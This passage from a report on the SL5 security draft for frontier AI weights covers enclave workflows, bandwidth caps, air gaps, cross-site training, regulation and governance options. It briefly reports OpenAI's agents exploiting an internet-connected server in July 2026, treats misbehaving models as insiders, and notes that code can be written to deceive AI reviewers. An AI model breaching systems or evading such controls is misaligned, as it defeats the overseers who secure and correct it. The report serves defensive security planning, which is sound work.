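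If the training cluster had only SL3 protection, a state could also steal the weights there before the developer moved them to the secure building. This makes the SL5 draft more important for training, even though it is less finished.

### A week of research under the SL5 draft

Suppose a researcher has an idea for a better training method. The draft sets no deadlines for reviews, so the days in this example are illustrative.

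On Monday she goes to her company's office in San Francisco, which has a secure area connected to the SL5 Network. She leaves her phone outside and passes through two interlocking doors. Inside, she can't search the web or join a video call, and new software from outside has to go through the staging area. Writing code is otherwise fairly quick, because researchers can run experimental code on the outer network without a full human review. AI models can run experiments there too, in confined environments with few privileges.

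Wherever someone can use the SL5 Network, two authorized people must always be present, and only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort. Taken literally, these rules would require a company to give every researcher its highest clearance or have custodians escort them all day. Giving every researcher the highest clearance would weaken the distinction between levels, and escorting them would be very expensive.

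Suppose a researcher wants to test an idea on the company's best model, whose weights are in an enclave. Nobody may edit code interactively there. Her program first has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, which the accelerators check before running it. An intruder who controls the host computer therefore can't simply start a program that copies the weights.

The company must also make sure an attacker can't combine several approved operations to leak data. One option is to allow only a few large operations that experts have verified in advance, but this could make the software harder to write.

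The program is ready on Thursday. Starting it would probably count as an operation on the weights, so two people, including at least one custodian, have to approve it.

On Friday she reads the results. Measurements and summaries pass easily through the capped connection, but she can't copy a checkpoint to her own machine and explore it. To examine the weights, she has to write an analysis program and have it signed too. After a crash, she can't log in to the faulty machine as she would on an ordinary cluster, and every new diagnostic tool needs approval.

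#### Where the time goes

Most of the delay comes from repeating this cycle. Restarts split one ByteDance job into 28 runs in ten days. If ten of those restarts had brought in new code and each change had waited a day for approval, the work could have taken 20 days. Engineers could reduce the delay by letting the old version run while they waited, unless it contained a serious error.

AI could speed up the reviews, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to deceive an AI reviewer. A simpler training program would help more reliably, because reviewers would have less to check.

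Repairs would also take longer, because a custodian would have to stay with any visiting technician the whole time. Meta's Llama 3 training run had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day. Software can often work around a broken machine, but someone eventually has to replace the part.

The cap causes a different problem when AI does the research, because a large group of AI agents could easily produce more output than it allows. At four bytes per token, a limit of 4 kilobytes per second would let out about 1,000 tokens per second. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or having the best model send only a plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. With the second option, the weaker models may make mistakes that the best one would have avoided.

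In return, the air gap would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took in July 2026, because their software server would have had no internet connection to exploit. It wouldn't have stopped them from attacking other machines on the same network. Thiergart and colleagues count misbehaving models as insiders but leave specific measures against them to later versions.

### Why one enclave can't span two sites

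When two sites train one model together, they must exchange corrections for every parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, one set takes up 2 terabytes, as much as the weights. If the sites exchanged a set every ten seconds, they would need a connection of about 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. An intruder who gained control of that connection could send out the uncompressed weights in ten seconds.

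Encryption would protect the data from someone who tapped the cable, but not from someone who controlled a machine at either end. The draft therefore forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Data too large for the cap must travel under guard on encrypted physical media.

A courier could easily carry 2 terabytes between the sites, but frequent trips would be difficult. With a daily trip, the sites would make one exchange a day instead of the 8,640 they would make at one every ten seconds, so each site would have to train alone for a day before combining its results with the other's. The draft mentions this approach as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that training across sites may prove infeasible under the rule.

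This matters because a single site may not have enough electricity for the largest runs. Amazon's Project Rainier already draws an estimated 751 megawatts. The wording is also ambiguous, since a campus with several adjacent halls could perhaps count as one facility. If it does, many large clusters could comply without training across cities.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues single out three questions that could change the design:

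- Can private companies vet staff well enough, or do they need access to government clearances and intelligence?
- Can anyone reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned?
- Can a long-distance connection withstand a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row?

Progress on the third question could make training across sites easier, but it would not remove the need for a cap, because a secure cable still carries whatever the machines at either end send.

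An appendix lists smaller gaps. The draft does not yet specify the size of the bandwidth cap or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Suitable accelerators may not be available in time, since current ones such as Blackwell still depend on the host processor for part of their isolation. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

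Another unsettled question is who should approve the buildings. Government agencies accredit secure rooms for classified work, but under the draft the company's own security chief or site manager would approve them. That person would be under pressure to open on schedule, so self-approval is much weaker evidence of security than an outside inspection.

*Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) used a method from safety engineering to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a state attacker. The method starts from what must not go wrong rather than from a list of controls, which may make some disputes easier to settle. Comer and Young found that looking at users' needs helped resolve arguments about security, but that making the general results more precise required specialists.

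MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's team at the task force is also building prototype SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. The prototypes could provide the first real measurements of how much the rules slow research.

### The objection about cost and competition

The main objection to SL5 is that a developer adopting it alone would fall behind. The developer would pay for special buildings and spend days on approvals while competitors changed their code freely. An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, argues that protecting against attacks by states would greatly slow research on AI capabilities and safety. It also estimates that frontier companies are at least several years away from even a reduced version of RAND's SL5 measures.

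Thiergart accepts part of this. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, she said that government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to live near a data centre. The draft's secure offices in cities address the relocation problem, and its private vetting system partly addresses the slow clearances.

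The task force replies that developers can prepare now and accept most of the inconvenience later. This is convincing for long-term projects such as new buildings or chips, because a developer that waited until its model was dangerous enough to need SL5 would start them too late.

The reply is weaker for the daily delays, which would begin when a company switched the standard on. That would probably be when AI was improving fastest and competition was most intense, so the company might keep postponing the decision. It would need a fixed trigger, such as a measured capability, or an assurance that its competitors would face the same rules.

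Companies have too little reason to pay for full protection themselves, because a theft by a foreign state would harm the whole country as well as the company. Governments could change these incentives. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Thiergart has suggested rewarding secure companies with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

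### What the law requires

None of the rules covered here require SL4 or SL5. They differ mainly in whether they require a developer to be secure or only to explain its security.

| Rule | Required security | Required disclosure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adequate protection; the code requires a goal that covers outside criminals and insiders | Reports to the European Commission, including on stolen weights | The Commission's AI Office |
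| California's SB 53 | No set level | A public description of how the developer protects unreleased weights | The attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | No set level | A public safety framework and reports of incidents | A new state office; the attorney general can sue |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to give both the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. "Adequate" is vague, so the safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice gives more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's requirement applies to all developers of these models.

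Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders, which makes the requirement similar to SL3. They must also keep a register of every place where unreleased weights are stored, which addresses the danger of forgotten checkpoints. If someone steals the weights, a signatory should send the Commission a first report within five days of learning about the theft.

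Anthropic signed the code, although it doesn't claim that its ASL-3 standard stops insiders with access to the weights. Regulators may therefore have to decide how much protection against insiders is enough. A company can argue that two-party approval and monitoring are already enough.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can learn what a company has promised by requesting information, but it needs access and specialists to test a training cluster.

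#### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but they may leave out details that would endanger their security.

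The law sets no minimum standard, but a developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make false statements about doing so. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy could copy a frontier model without triggering the reporting duty, even though the theft might cause harm years later.

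New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A permanent office could build expertise that a prosecutor who acts only after a violation would lack.

### Lessons from other dangerous industries

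Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The systems had four elements in common, and companies complied less when one of them was weak:

1. An organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run the system.
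2. Clear security requirements.
3. Audits, inspections or other ways to check whether companies meet the requirements.
4. Penalties, or benefits that the organisation can take away.

California's law has penalties but no common security requirement or routine inspections. The EU has requirements, fines and an enforcement authority, though their effect depends largely on how thoroughly the AI Office checks compliance. RAND's SL3 framework could supply the requirements for either system, but it has no enforcement mechanism, and a company that adopts it voluntarily can stop when the controls become inconvenient.

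Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the rules to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the industry. They compare four approaches for the United States:

| Approach | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
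| Certification by an industry group | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Mandatory standards would require an act of Congress and a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Inspectors would visit sites, government teams would try to break in, and the institute could suspend a developer's operations. Because every high-risk developer would face the same rules, this approach deals best with the fear of falling behind domestic competitors, though it would not restrain foreign ones.

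Approval for federal sales would be easier to introduce, but a developer could avoid it by giving up government customers. An industry group would understand the practical problems of training better than most regulators, but might choose lenient rules to attract members. Even self-regulation could help with the SL5 draft's question about vetting if developers had more access to government personnel checks and penetration testing, as Mitch and colleagues suggest.

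The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements from AI companies. The "high" rating for mandatory standards assumes a regulator with enough skilled people, but developers and intelligence agencies also want the same few specialists. Without enough specialists, inspectors could confirm that a company's documents included a bandwidth cap but might miss a maintenance line that bypassed it.
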